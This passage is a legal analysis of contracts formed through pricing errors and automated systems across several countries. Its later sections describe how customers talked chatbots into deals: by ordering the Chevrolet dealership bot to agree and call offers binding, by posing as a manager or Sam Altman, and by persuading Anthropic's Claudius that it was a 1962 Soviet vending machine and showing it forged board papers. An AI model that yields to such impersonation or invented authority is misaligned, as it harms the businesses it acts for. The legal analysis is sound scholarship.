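In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), decided by the Supreme Court of California, a Lexus dealer's newspaper advertisement offered a used 1995 Jaguar for $25,995 instead of the intended $37,995 because of the newspaper's typing and proofreading errors. Brian Donovan had seen similar Jaguars elsewhere for $8,000 to $10,000 more, but the trial court found that he was unaware of the mistake. A salesperson had told him that a Lexus dealer might offer better prices on Jaguars than a Jaguar dealer would. When he tried to pay, the staff told him the price was wrong. The manager apologised, offered to pay for his fuel and time, and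 offered him the car for $37,016. Donovan declined and sued.

The court agreed with him that there was a contract but allowed the dealer to *rescind* it, meaning to undo it. It adopted part of section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the later edition of the summary of US law that defines an offer. Section 153 covers two situations. In one, the buyer had reason to know of the mistake or caused it. In the other, the buyer may be entirely innocent, but enforcing the contract would be *unconscionable*, which roughly means grossly unfair. The dealer therefore had to prove four things:

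1. It was mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract.
2. The mistake had a material effect on the exchange, to the dealer's disadvantage.
3. The dealer did not bear the risk of the mistake.
4. Enforcement would be unconscionable.

The price was 32% too low, so the dealer would have lost more than $9,000 on the car, and Donovan would have gained $12,000 by turning up and offering to pay. Most of the judges thought this was unconscionable. They also thought that ordinary carelessness did not make the dealer bear the risk of the mistake, since "no consumer reasonably can expect 100 percent accuracy" in car advertisements.

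During the trial, the judge asked Donovan whether a customer could buy a million-dollar yacht for a thousand dollars if the printer left off some zeros, and Donovan said yes. The Supreme Court rightly used this answer against his argument that dealers must always sell at the advertised price. But it is a poor reason for letting sellers out of bargains with unsuspecting buyers, because anyone offered a yacht at that price would know something was wrong, and the older rule about knowledge already protects the seller. Two judges dissented, partly because the dealer had never asked to rescind. Nobody had presented evidence on whether enforcement would be unconscionable, and the dissenters thought the sale would probably have had only a slight economic effect on the dealer.

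Who bears the risk of a mistake could matter more when AI sets the price. Under section 154 of the Restatement, parties bear that risk if they know their information is limited but go ahead regardless. The court stressed that the Lexus dealer had made an isolated slip and had no practice of "deliberate indifference" to errors. A shop that ignored repeated pricing errors by its AI system would find it hard to make the same argument. The court also distinguished clerical errors from errors of judgement, because a seller held to a bad judgement is still held to a deal it meant to make. An 80% discount granted by a chatbot is hard to classify, because it is not a typing error but nobody at the shop meant to offer it.

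### Germany

German law starts with the seller's mistake and addresses the buyer's knowledge later. Under section 119 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), people who say something they did not mean to say can *avoid* (cancel) their statement, even if the other side could not have noticed the mistake.

The Federal Court of Justice applied this to a web shop on 26 January 2005. An employee had entered a price of €2,650 for a notebook computer, but faulty software displayed it on the website as €245. A customer ordered one, the shop's system accepted the order automatically, and the notebook arrived with an invoice for €245. The court held that the shop could still avoid the contract, because it saw no difference between software that garbles a price and an employee who mistypes it. Ackermann (2013) objects that the court skipped a step. The automatic email accepting the order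 bound the shop, and probably nobody there had any belief, right or wrong, about the price in that email. Ackermann thinks the court was really attributing the earlier pricing error to the shop's acceptance, and that there is a good case for doing so. A seller that divides its work among staff and software should find it neither easier nor harder to escape a mistake than a seller who does everything alone.

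But German law does not excuse every computer-related error. In 2009 the same court refused to help a company that had issued securities linked to the price of gold. The terms contained a ratio of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which made the company's obligation ten times as large. The staff who entered the ratio had confused gold with silver, but they typed the number they intended. German lawyers call this a mistake of motive, which usually gives no right to avoid the contract. An automatic repricing tool that calculates correctly from false data, like the one that sold £6 items for 67p, looks more like the gold case than the notebook case. A chatbot's invented discount fits neither case very well, since no employee entered a correct figure that the software then corrupted.

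A seller who can avoid the contract must do so promptly after discovering the mistake. According to bevh, a trade association for German online retailers, courts have treated 14 days as the upper limit, and one court allowed a large online retailer no more than four days. Under section 122, the seller must also compensate the buyer for losses caused by relying on the contract, such as the cost of hiring a van to collect the goods, but not for the lost bargain. A buyer who knew or should have known of the mistake gets no compensation.

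A buyer's knowledge can also defeat the claim directly. In February 2014, the managing director of a German insulation company saw petrol generators in an online shop for €24 each, plus tax. He recognised the price as an error and ordered ten to resell, since his company had no use for them. At about the same time, someone looked up the market price on the same computer, and the next day an acquaintance used it to order ten more. The shop said it paid €2,642 for each generator. The OLG Düsseldorf, a regional appeal court, held that the shop's automatic "order confirmation" had created a contract, but that the company could not enforce it because section 242 of the Civil Code requires the parties to act in good faith. That rule may be useful in AI cases, because a court can apply it without deciding what sort of mistake the software made.

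### Article 8 and the risk of automation

Article 8, the optional rule in the UNCITRAL model law, stops a buyer from relying on an automated system's output if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller did not expect it. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL explains that this may mean there is no contract, or that a particular term does not apply. The article covers both systems that malfunction and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result, which is how language models usually fail. It does not cover a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 in an order form.

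If either condition fails, the usual principle applies and the business bears the risk of its system's output. Article 8 is therefore stricter on buyers than the Singapore rule in one way and more lenient in another. A buyer loses if they merely should have known of the error, even without any sharp practice. But a seller who should have foreseen the error also loses, whereas Digilandmall and the Lexus dealer did not lose merely because they were careless.

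Much depends on how precisely the seller should have foreseen the error. Any shop that uses a chatbot can expect some wrong answers, but UNCITRAL tells courts to consider the circumstances of the particular action, including the type of transaction and the usual practices of the trade. Under this approach, a shop could know that chatbots make things up and still be unable to foresee an 80% discount. A shop whose chatbot gave the same discount last month would have a much weaker argument. UNCITRAL also left the burden of proof to national law, and that burden may decide many cases because customers rarely know a system's history.

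Article 8's practical importance is uncertain. Kern warns in *From Code to Consent* (2026) that states may adopt the optional articles unevenly, and notes that there are no case studies of national adoption yet.

### Rules that favour the customer

Some consumer laws are tougher on sellers. The California rule that Donovan relied on requires car dealers to sell a vehicle at its advertised price until the vehicle is sold or the advertisement expires. A dealer who breaks the rule can lose its licence. Because of this rule, the court treated the advertisement as a binding offer, but still let the dealer rescind.

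Quebec's Consumer Protection Act has a similar ban on charging more than the advertised price. The ban itself makes no exception for honest mistakes, which leaves room for the argument Donovan made unsuccessfully in California. Quebec also requires many shops with scanners to compensate customers when the till charges more than the displayed price. Since May 2025, customers have received the item free if it costs C$15 or less, and C$15 off if it costs more. Under Michigan's 2011 scanner law, an overcharged customer can get the difference plus a bonus of ten times that amount, with the bonus limited to between $1 and $5.

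Scanner laws don't help Ben, because they deal with errors in the shop's favour. A shopper who spots an overcharge and collects the bonus knowingly profits from a pricing error, but the legislature has approved this. The bonus gives shoppers a reason to check their receipts and shops a reason to keep their prices accurate.

Air travellers in the United States once had stronger protection than Ben. In 2011 the Department of Transportation banned airlines from raising the price of a ticket after the customer had paid, and it initially applied the ban to mistaken fares. In May 2015 it announced that, until it made a new rule on mistaken fares, it would not enforce the ban against airlines that could show a fare was a mistake. Those airlines had to reimburse customers for reasonable expenses they had incurred in reliance on the ticket, such as a non-refundable hotel room. Much as under section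 122 of the German code, the customer loses the bargain but should not lose money.

### Ben and Cara

The legal systems differ most over buyers who did not know about the mistake. The table covers serious pricing errors where no special consumer rule or contract term applies.

| | Buyer knew | Buyer should have known | Buyer had no reason to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Void | Unclear | Binding |
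| Singapore | Void | Binding, unless the buyer also acted improperly | Binding |
| California | Seller can rescind | Seller can rescind | Seller can rescind if enforcement would be unconscionable |
| Germany | Seller can avoid and owes nothing | Seller can avoid and owes nothing | Seller can avoid but must cover reliance losses |
| Article 8 | Buyer cannot rely on an output the seller could not have expected | Same | Buyer can rely on it |

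In addition, the California entries apply only if the seller does not bear the risk of the mistake, and the German entries apply only if the mistake is of a kind that allows avoidance.

Ben loses nearly everywhere. The only real difficulty is proving that he guessed the price was a mistake. He bought one laptop and told nobody, so the shop's evidence is the price, which was 99% below normal. The Singapore printers and the iPad that MediaWorld sold for €15 were both about 98% below. The Italian lawyer's argument that constant promotions confuse shoppers helps Ben less if the shop was running no promotions. A Singapore court could set the sale aside even without finding that he actually knew, because he suspected a mistake and kept quiet.

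*Digilandmall* does not quite settle the case of a buyer like Ben. The 778 people who did not sue ordered about three printers each on average, and the court had no reason to examine what they knew. Some may not have known what a laser printer cost. Buyers who never check the normal price leave less evidence of what they knew than those who do, which seems to reward them perversely for not looking. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this, because a court can treat buyers who avoid checking for fear of what they will find as if they had checked.

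Buying 40 laptops makes Cara's position worse, mainly because she cannot say, as Ben could, that she thought the laptop was old or faulty and was worth a £10 gamble. She planned to resell hers, so she must have believed they were worth much more than £10 each, and she probably knew roughly how much. A large order does not prove knowledge by itself, since a trader who finds a genuine clearance sale will also buy in bulk, but it is strong evidence when the price is absurd and the buyer knows what the goods are worth.

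Messages can remove the remaining doubt. If Cara wrote to a friend that they should order before the shop noticed, she could hardly deny knowing about the mistake. Other people's messages matter too, since anyone who ordered after reading the Reddit post about Coles had seen that the poster assumed the price was a mistake. The trial judge in Singapore drew a similar inference about the six friends, reasoning that if the first friend was willing to raise the possibility of an error with 54 people, he would surely have discussed it with the people closest to him.

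Ben and Cara's best hope would be Article 8, in a country that had adopted it. If the shop's pricing software had produced the same £10 price the month before and the shop had done nothing, the shop could reasonably have expected it to happen again. Article 8 would then not stop Ben from relying on the price. But the article leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, so the shop could still argue that the contract was void.

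### A believable bargain

Suppose the shop's software mistakenly lists the £1,000 laptop at £600 in the week before Black Friday. Finn thinks this is a good deal, wonders briefly whether the price is a mistake, and buys one.

A 40% discount in November proves little, because Finn can say that shops clear stock then, which is a natural explanation for the price of a single laptop. In England and Singapore he will very probably keep the laptop. The Singapore judges required a "real reason to suppose the existence of a mistake" before a buyer has to make enquiries, and a passing thought about a plausible discount hardly amounts to one. The outcome would be different if he had seen the correct price elsewhere on the page, or if a friend who worked at the shop had told him about the software fault.

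German courts have let buyers keep remarkable bargains when the seller chose the risk. Dastis (2015), in *eBay-»Schnäppchen«*, calls one 2014 case a typical eBay bargain. A seller started the bidding for a used car at €1 and then called off the auction, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the bidder's claim to damages even though the car was worth thousands. That seller meant to start at €1, whereas Finn's shop did not mean to charge £600. If the shop's software garbled a price that an employee had entered correctly, the shop could avoid the sale under German law even if Finn knew nothing of the mistake, though it would have to cover any expenses he had incurred in reliance on the sale.

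California outcomes are the hardest to predict. The 40% error is larger than the 32% in *Donovan*, and the court cited cases in which it had excused errors of 28% and even 7%. Those cases involved construction bids, where a small percentage can be a very large sum. A £400 loss on one laptop is a much less convincing example of gross unfairness, unless the shop sold thousands. The outcome is similarly uncertain for the BMW dealership's offer to Giacomelli, which was about 36% too high. Even if a Californian court accepted that he suspected nothing, the dealership could cite *Donovan*.

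Finn can protect himself by asking the shop before he buys. If the shop's chatbot reads prices from the same faulty database as the website, its answer is about as weak as evidence as the second website was for the fourth friend. A written reply from an employee is much better evidence that Finn was honest. In California, he might not be able to keep the bargain even with such a reply. In a 1960 case that the *Donovan* judges relied on, a building contractor assured a school district that the figures in its bid were correct, and the court still let the contractor withdraw after the district had accepted.

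## What if the customer talked the chatbot into the deal?

Ben and Finn came across prices that were already wrong, but Dev and Eve caused the errors themselves. Dev argued with the shop's chatbot for an hour until it gave him 80% off, and Eve got her price by telling it that she was the manager. People have done both to real chatbots. The best-known episodes happened at a Californian car dealership, a small British shop, and a shop that Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, ran as an experiment.

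### A Tahoe for a dollar

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, had a chatbot on its website that ran on ChatGPT. Chris White, a software engineer looking at cars on the site, asked it to write computer code, and it did. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how White's screenshots spread online and drew people who wanted to see what else the chatbot would do.

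One of them was Chris Bakke, an engineer at the social media company X. According to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1*, he instructed the chatbot to agree with its customer and to call its offers legally binding, then said he had a dollar to spend on a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot told him he had a deal. New Tahoes start at roughly $60,000.

Colin Fraser got a far more believable price by posing as a manager of the dealership, telling the chatbot what deal to offer, and then bargaining with it as a customer. The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* reports that the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax fell from $18,633 to $17,300, about 7%, and that the chatbot added a weekend at a resort. The dealership then tightened the chatbot's limits, but someone got around them by posing as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

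The dealership honoured none of these offers, and neither man seems to have tried to force it to. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot to several hundred dealers, switched it off on the Watsonville site. Its chief executive told Business Insider that people had been "at it for hours" and that the chatbot had resisted most of them. The logs the reporter saw support this, so the viral screenshots were a small selection of successes. Journalists, including Landymore in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1*, quickly declared that the dollar offer was not legally binding. They were very probably right, but no court considered the question.

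### Eighty per cent off

The only source for the British episode is a request for legal advice that the shop's owner posted on Reddit on 6 February 2026. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* quotes the owner at length. The chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the owner was away, and had worked without trouble for more than six months. It could also take down orders and contact details.

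The customer reportedly got the chatbot to demonstrate its arithmetic, steered the conversation to percentages off an imaginary order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot produced a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. After the checkout rejected the code, the customer paid a deposit on an order that came to more than £8,000. If £8,000 was the full price, the customer expected to pay about £1,600.

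The owner cancelled the order and the customer threatened to sue. Some Reddit users took the customer's side, while others thought the customer would lose in court. The owner refunded the deposit, and there is no sign of a lawsuit. The claim that the customer was only pretending to be impressed is the owner's guess, based on the chat log.

### Anthropic's shop

Project Vend gave an AI system real control over prices, which the British chatbot never had. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, dealt with customers over the messaging app Slack and set the prices at the checkout. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make it misbehave from the start.

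Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes. Claudius let other people use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

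The company then gave Claudius newer models, better tools and procedures to follow. It also added a second AI agent, "Seymour Cash", to act as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up from December, reports that the number of discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived and that giveaways halved. Some of the generosity continued in other forms, since Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Part of the improvement also came from the employees, who had grown tired of asking for discounts.

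In mid-November 2025, Claudius began a three-week trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's article about the trial, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, nearly 70 journalists tried to sway it. Over more than 140 messages, reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited a company rule that did not exist and demanded that it stop charging. All prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", which the newspaper later returned, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. When the version with Cash in charge took over, Long produced forged board papers that suspended Cash's authority, and everything became free again.

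Nobody in Project Vend cheated anybody, because Anthropic had invited both groups to try to talk the model into deals. The experiment is therefore evidence about how models yield to persuasion, but not much evidence about what a customer may keep. The model also had fewer safeguards than the ones the public uses, an Anthropic manager told Stern, and the company has since released newer models, so even the evidence about persuasion is limited.

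### Why the shop usually wins

A chatbot's "yes" helps to make a contract only if a reasonable person would think that the company meant it. The best-known American case on this is *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999). Pepsi's advertisement showed a teenager landing a Harrier jet at school, with a caption pricing it at 7,000,000 "Pepsi Points". Customers could buy points for ten cents each, so John Leonard raised about $700,000 and sent a cheque for an aircraft that he knew cost around $23 million.

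In an opinion reproduced in Open Casebook's *Introduction to contracts and these course materials*, Judge Kimba Wood explained at some length why the advertisement was funny. She added that even someone who didn't know what a Harrier costs would see that $700,000 was "a deal too good to be true". An appeals court affirmed the decision for substantially the same reasons, according to FindLaw.

Pepsi also won because an advertisement is not normally an offer, but that reasoning would not have helped the dealership much, because a chatbot that tells one customer that one car is theirs at a stated price is not advertising. It also matters that Pepsi made its own joke, while in Watsonville the customer made it. But the legal test is what a reasonable person in Bakke's position would have understood. Bakke had dictated the chatbot's answer, so he could learn nothing from it about what the dealer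 wanted.

An absurdly low price does not by itself defeat a contract. Wood's opinion discusses *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), in which a Minnesota shop advertised three fur coats, worth up to $100, for $1 each, first come, first served. The shop turned Morris Lefkowitz away because its "house rules" reserved the coats for women, and the court held that there was a contract. The 99% discount was believable because shops sometimes sell a few items at a loss to attract customers. A dealer has no comparable reason to sell a single Tahoe for $1 in a private chat.

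The customer may also have notice that the chatbot lacks authority. Helms and colleagues borrow an illustration from the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills him. The dog begins making trips he never asked for, and he must pay for those too because the shopkeeper couldn't tell them apart from the others. A company may have to honour its chatbot's unauthorised deals for the same reason.

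A customer has a much weaker claim to a deal if he manipulated the chatbot into offering it, which is roughly what Bakke did. Helms and colleagues see "almost no chance" that a court would enforce an agreement that a customer obtained by telling a chatbot to agree to everything. The British customer was less blatant but had a clearer warning, because the shop's checkout had refused the code.

Ben already loses under the law of mistake, even though he did nothing to cause the error. A customer who worked on a chatbot for an hour helped cause its error, and under section 153 of the Restatement that would count against the customer if a court decided that persistence is a fault.

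UNCITRAL's Article 8 depends on the error being unexpected, so it may protect the shop less well here. In 2023, the dealership could have said that nobody expects such an error. After several years of similar stories, a shop that lets a chatbot issue discounts can hardly be surprised when a customer coaxes it into a large one.

### What can be said for the customer

None of this makes hard bargaining unlawful. A customer in England or the United States may ask a human sales assistant for 80% off, flatter the assistant and keep coming back to ask again. If the assistant gives in, the shop must normally honour the sale because the assistant had apparent authority to make it. Replacing the assistant with a chatbot should not give the shop a new right to cancel.

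Some online shops invite bargaining by installing Nibble, a chatbot that haggles with customers. When one shop's Nibble chatbot attracted attention in July 2024, Fortune (2024) found that social media users who couldn't fool it competed for the best discount instead. One of them assumed that the shop had fixed the lowest price in software that the chatbot could not change. That assumption is sensible, and it works in the customer's favour because someone who believes it can push as hard as they like and still honestly think the shop will accept any price they reach.

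Such a customer has a strong legal position. Helms and colleagues point out that a company that presents its chatbot as a way to make contracts may have to bear the consequences of a malfunction, unless a reasonable customer would see that something had gone wrong. The same reasoning would apply to a commercial shop built like Claudius, where an AI system can change the price at the till. The shop would have given the system actual authority over prices, so it could hardly complain that customers trusted the price they were charged.

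A believable discount may bind even a shop that never invited haggling. Wood's opinion in *Leonard* mentions *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court ordered the sale of a farm although the sellers insisted the deal was a drunken bluff. A hidden joke doesn't undo a deal if the other side reasonably took the words seriously. A shop whose chatbot gives 10% off a £1,000 laptop is in much the same position, because it did not mean to sell at £900 but the buyer had no way to know that.

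The comparison with a human assistant doesn't hold for larger discounts. An assistant's eventual yes is some evidence of what the shop will accept, because the assistant knows roughly what the goods cost and doesn't want to lose the job. A chatbot's yes after an hour of pressure is much weaker evidence. The experiments on sycophancy showed that language models quite often abandon correct answers when a user just insists, and Claudius gave away tungsten cubes while under instructions to make a profit. A customer who knows this can't honestly treat the chatbot's final answer as evidence of what the shop wants. But many customers don't know it, and the chatbot's yes may look to them just like an assistant giving in. So the customer's understanding of chatbots matters, and a software engineer may lose a case that a pensioner would win on the same transcript.

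### Where haggling turns into misrepresentation

In England and Wales, a *misrepresentation* is a false statement by one party that induces the other to enter a contract, according to a 2026 New Law Journal article on AI systems. Such a contract is voidable.

Persistence alone can never meet this definition, because a customer who keeps asking for a discount isn't stating a fact. Flattery comes a little closer, since a customer who pretends to admire a chatbot's arithmetic is saying something untrue, but a court would be unlikely to treat an insincere compliment as fraud. To escape a deal obtained in either way, a shop has to rely on what the customer knew.

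The same is generally true of a customer who exploits a model's tendency to agree. An instruction to say yes to everything is neither true nor false, but it can become a misrepresentation if the customer disguises it as coming from the company, because that is a false claim about who wrote it. Bakke's instruction is a borderline case. It resembled those that developers use to set up a chatbot, but he didn't claim to be a developer.

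Tough negotiation does not excuse false statements of fact. An English court found that the supplier NIVE had made a fraudulent misrepresentation to its customer Rembrandt while renegotiating the price. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court undid the new contract and reinstated the earlier, cheaper one. A customer who invents a lower price at a rival shop misleads the seller in the same way.

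It used to be less clear whether anyone could deceive a machine in this sense. The High Court in England considered the question in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007). Renault offered discounted cars to members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their families, and a firm called Fleetpro took the orders. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007) reports 217 cars in ten months, far more than Renault had expected. The orders arrived by email with a code that marked the buyer as eligible, and an assistant typed them into Renault's computer. According to Pinsent Masons, the judge called the assistant the "last human brain in contact with the claim".

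The judge held that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine, provided that the machine would have processed the transaction differently if it had been given the truth. That condition is easy to check for software with fixed rules, since a wrong code doesn't unlock the discount. A language model may respond differently each time, but the shop can rerun the conversation without the false sentence, which it could never do with a human assistant. It can do this a hundred times if necessary and count how often the discount still appears.

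The better view is that even an absurd story can be a misrepresentation if the customer tells it to get the goods and it works. Claudius eventually went along with the claim that it was a vending machine in Moscow in 1962, a story no human sales assistant would believe. English law does not generally excuse a fraudster because the victim was gullible. Likewise, the newsroom's forged board papers would be unacceptable in a real shop even if a careful manager would have spotted them.

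### Dev's contract and Eve's contract

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a deal that a customer talked a chatbot into. Coverage of recent disputes, such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), concerns answers that chatbots made up unprompted and that sounded like company policy. The Hangzhou ruling on the 100,000-yuan promise is the closest, but that user was trying to correct the app, and no purchase was involved. The outcomes for Dev and Eve therefore have to be worked out from general principles.

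Dev should lose. He talked the shop's chatbot into cutting the price of a £1,000 laptop to £200, but the chatbot was there to answer questions. If the checkout rejects his code, as the British shop's did, he probably never had a contract at that price. If the checkout accepts it and the shop sends a confirmation, he has something that looks like a contract, and the shop must show he knew it didn't mean to sell at that price. The shop has good evidence because, unlike Ben, who left no trace of what he was thinking, Dev left an hour of conversation in which the chatbot repeatedly refused him, and each refusal made the shop's position clear to him.

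The rules on mistake that defeat Ben in England, Singapore and California should defeat Dev too. In Germany the shop's best argument would be the good-faith rule that defeated the buyer of ten generators. In each case the shop has to refund Dev's £200.

The customer's position would be much stronger if the website had said "make our assistant an offer". He could then argue that he did what the shop asked and did it well, and at 20% off he should win. At 80% off a new laptop he would have a real case but could still lose, because few sellers would knowingly let an assistant discount that much. He would also have been much safer if he had stopped at 10%, even without the invitation.

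Eve's contract is voidable in England whatever the size of her discount. She told the chatbot something false about who she was, and after *Renault* she can't argue that only a person can be deceived. Fraser's 7% off the Trax was believable, but a real buyer who got it by posing as the manager would also have had a voidable contract. The shop invited haggling, but that didn't permit Eve to impersonate the seller. If the discount was so large that she knew the shop would never have agreed to it, the contract may also be void.

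Undoing the sale is a better remedy for the shop than suing Eve for damages. Renault won on liability, but it could not prove that it had lost anything, because the buyers might not have paid more for the cars. The law professor Andrew Tettenborn noted that the court also refused to make Fleetpro hand over its profit. (Whether Eve has committed a crime is a separate question.)

Eve's only remaining argument is that her lie made no difference, perhaps because the chatbot was giving 15% off to anyone who asked that evening. English courts presume that a fraudulent statement had its intended effect, and she would need strong evidence to rebut that presumption. The shop's other chat logs from that evening might contain it.

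## Whose knowledge counts when software does the buying?

Ben, Cara and Dev lose because a court can work out what they knew when they placed their orders. That method depends on a person having paid attention to the purchase. A *personal agent*, AI software that searches, negotiates or buys on a user's behalf, could order a mispriced laptop while its owner is asleep. The owner doesn't know about the order, and software doesn't know things in the legal sense. If that were enough to make the sale binding, Ben could keep his £10 laptop by having software buy it.

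Singapore's highest court dealt with a version of this problem in a cryptocurrency dispute. The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI systems, and the judges relied heavily on that simplicity.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, began with a forgotten update. Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded currencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main *market maker*, meaning it continually offered to buy and sell so that customers always had someone to trade with. A program generated these offers using prices from other exchanges.

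On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords without updating the program, so it could no longer fetch prices and stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April so few of the existing offers remained that the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software. The software normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange, but Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether for when there were no offers. The market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades overnight, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoins.

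At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades, but its own terms described completed orders as irreversible, so B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake, so the law of unilateral mistake undid the sales. B2C2 was the seller, but like Ben, it wanted to keep a gain from someone else's error.

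### What the programmer knew

Four of the five judges found for B2C2. They held that two programs can make a contract even if nobody on either side knows about it at the time. Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor and consider what they would have agreed. The majority thought this artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade through software and neither had bargained for a chance to review the trades.

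B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The rules Boonen had written therefore determined how it responded to any input, and the majority held that the relevant knowledge was his, from when he wrote the program until the contracts formed. A programmer can't know in advance about one particular mistake, but it is enough to foresee a type of mistake and design the program to exploit it. It is also enough if the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns of the mistake before the contract forms and leaves the program running to take advantage.

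Boonen had done neither. The trial judge accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He first set it at "a very high number", then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he didn't know about Quoine's failure until after the trades. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". Quoine relied on his email, but he sent it after the contracts had formed, and the majority added that a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake would hardly have reacted that way.

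Quoine also lost because the mistake did not concern a term of the contract. The price came from both sides' software working as programmed. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail. The majority compared this to an English shipping case in which one company settled a claim for too little because it had the wrong date for the unloading of a ship. The other company noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

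This part of the ruling could cause trouble for shops. If an employee types £10 instead of £1,000, the mistake is plainly about the price. But if repricing software correctly follows its instructions using false data, as it did with the £6 items that sold for 67p, a buyer could argue that the shop charged the price its software was meant to produce and was mistaken only about the data. If that argument succeeded, the contract would not be void even if the buyer admitted guessing that something was wrong. The majority left open whether a Singapore court could still set such a contract aside on grounds of fairness.

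### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the mistake did not concern a term of the contracts, but he would still have let Quoine undo the trades. He relied on the court's more flexible power to set contracts aside in equity, the branch of law that softens strict rules where they would cause injustice.

Lord Mance objected that the majority's approach ignored market conditions at the time of the trades. Boonen could fail its test only if he had foreseen this particular breakdown, which was impossible, or had believed that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. When people trade in person, a court looks at the state of the market that day. Lord Mance saw no reason to ignore it just because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked "what an honest and reasonable trader would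 have understood", knowing the circumstances. Boonen's software was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could quickly see that nothing had happened elsewhere to explain the price, and his email showed what he had concluded.

Quoine's carelessness did not change Lord Mance's view. The same breakdown could have happened, he pointed out, if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He did worry about third parties, because B2C2's software could have resold the bitcoins to an innocent buyer before anyone woke up. For that reason he would have made the contracts voidable, which lets a court protect such a buyer, instead of void. (B2C2's software did sell almost a third of the bitcoins on other exchanges, but nobody argued that this prevented the reversal.)

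He also thought it unconscionable to keep a gain after realising it came from a mistake. Years earlier, in the English Court of Appeal, he had decided a case about a man who bought a car and found that the seller had mistakenly left a valuable number plate on it. The man refused to give the plate back, and the court made him pay for it.

The majority's position is strongest for professional traders, who know that their programs will make deals without review and can negotiate for a right to cancel. Lord Mance replied that the law helps people with many kinds of mistake that they could have avoided by writing better contracts. His argument is more persuasive for ordinary shopping. A shop and a customer who have never dealt with each other have not agreed to accept whatever their software does, and a customer who returns a laptop for a refund seldom loses much.

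### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority confined its test to deterministic programs. Boonen had chosen the number 10, so the court could ask him why. Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, explains why that question is harder to answer for a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Suppose a network sets a share's offer price. It gives a weight to each input, such as the market price and the trading volume, and an automatic process keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors. Even the programmers may be unable to explain why the weights have the values they do.

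Tan is concerned with networks that keep learning after deployment. A network with fixed weights should in theory give the same output for the same input, so Tan does not count it as non-deterministic. But fixing the weights does not solve the problem with the majority's test. The output may be repeatable without following from any rule a programmer chose, so nobody can explain it as Boonen explained his choice of 10.

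The programmer may also have nothing to do with the deal. Boonen was a director of the firm that made the money, but the engineers who build a personal agent have probably never heard of its owner or the shop. If only their knowledge counted, almost every owner would be safe from the law of mistake. The majority quoted two critics of the trial judgment, Low and Mik, who similarly warned that if traders can't know of a mistake in a contract they don't know exists, using software protects them completely from the law of mistake. Low and Mik thought this "cannot be correct".

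UNCITRAL considered including a rule on state of mind in its model law but left it out, partly because existing laws on the subject vary so much. The rule would have helped here because it would have covered buyers as well as sellers.

### Other ways to decide

*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) reviews several proposals by other scholars, including Dhanoa. Dhanoa thinks the court was wrong to treat the programmer as separate from the person who makes the contract, and that their relationship is more like that of lawyer and client. On this view, the client's knowledge is what matters, especially when the client has chosen a widely available program and used it. This proposal considers the right person's knowledge, but it doesn't solve the problem of the sleeping owner, who knows nothing.

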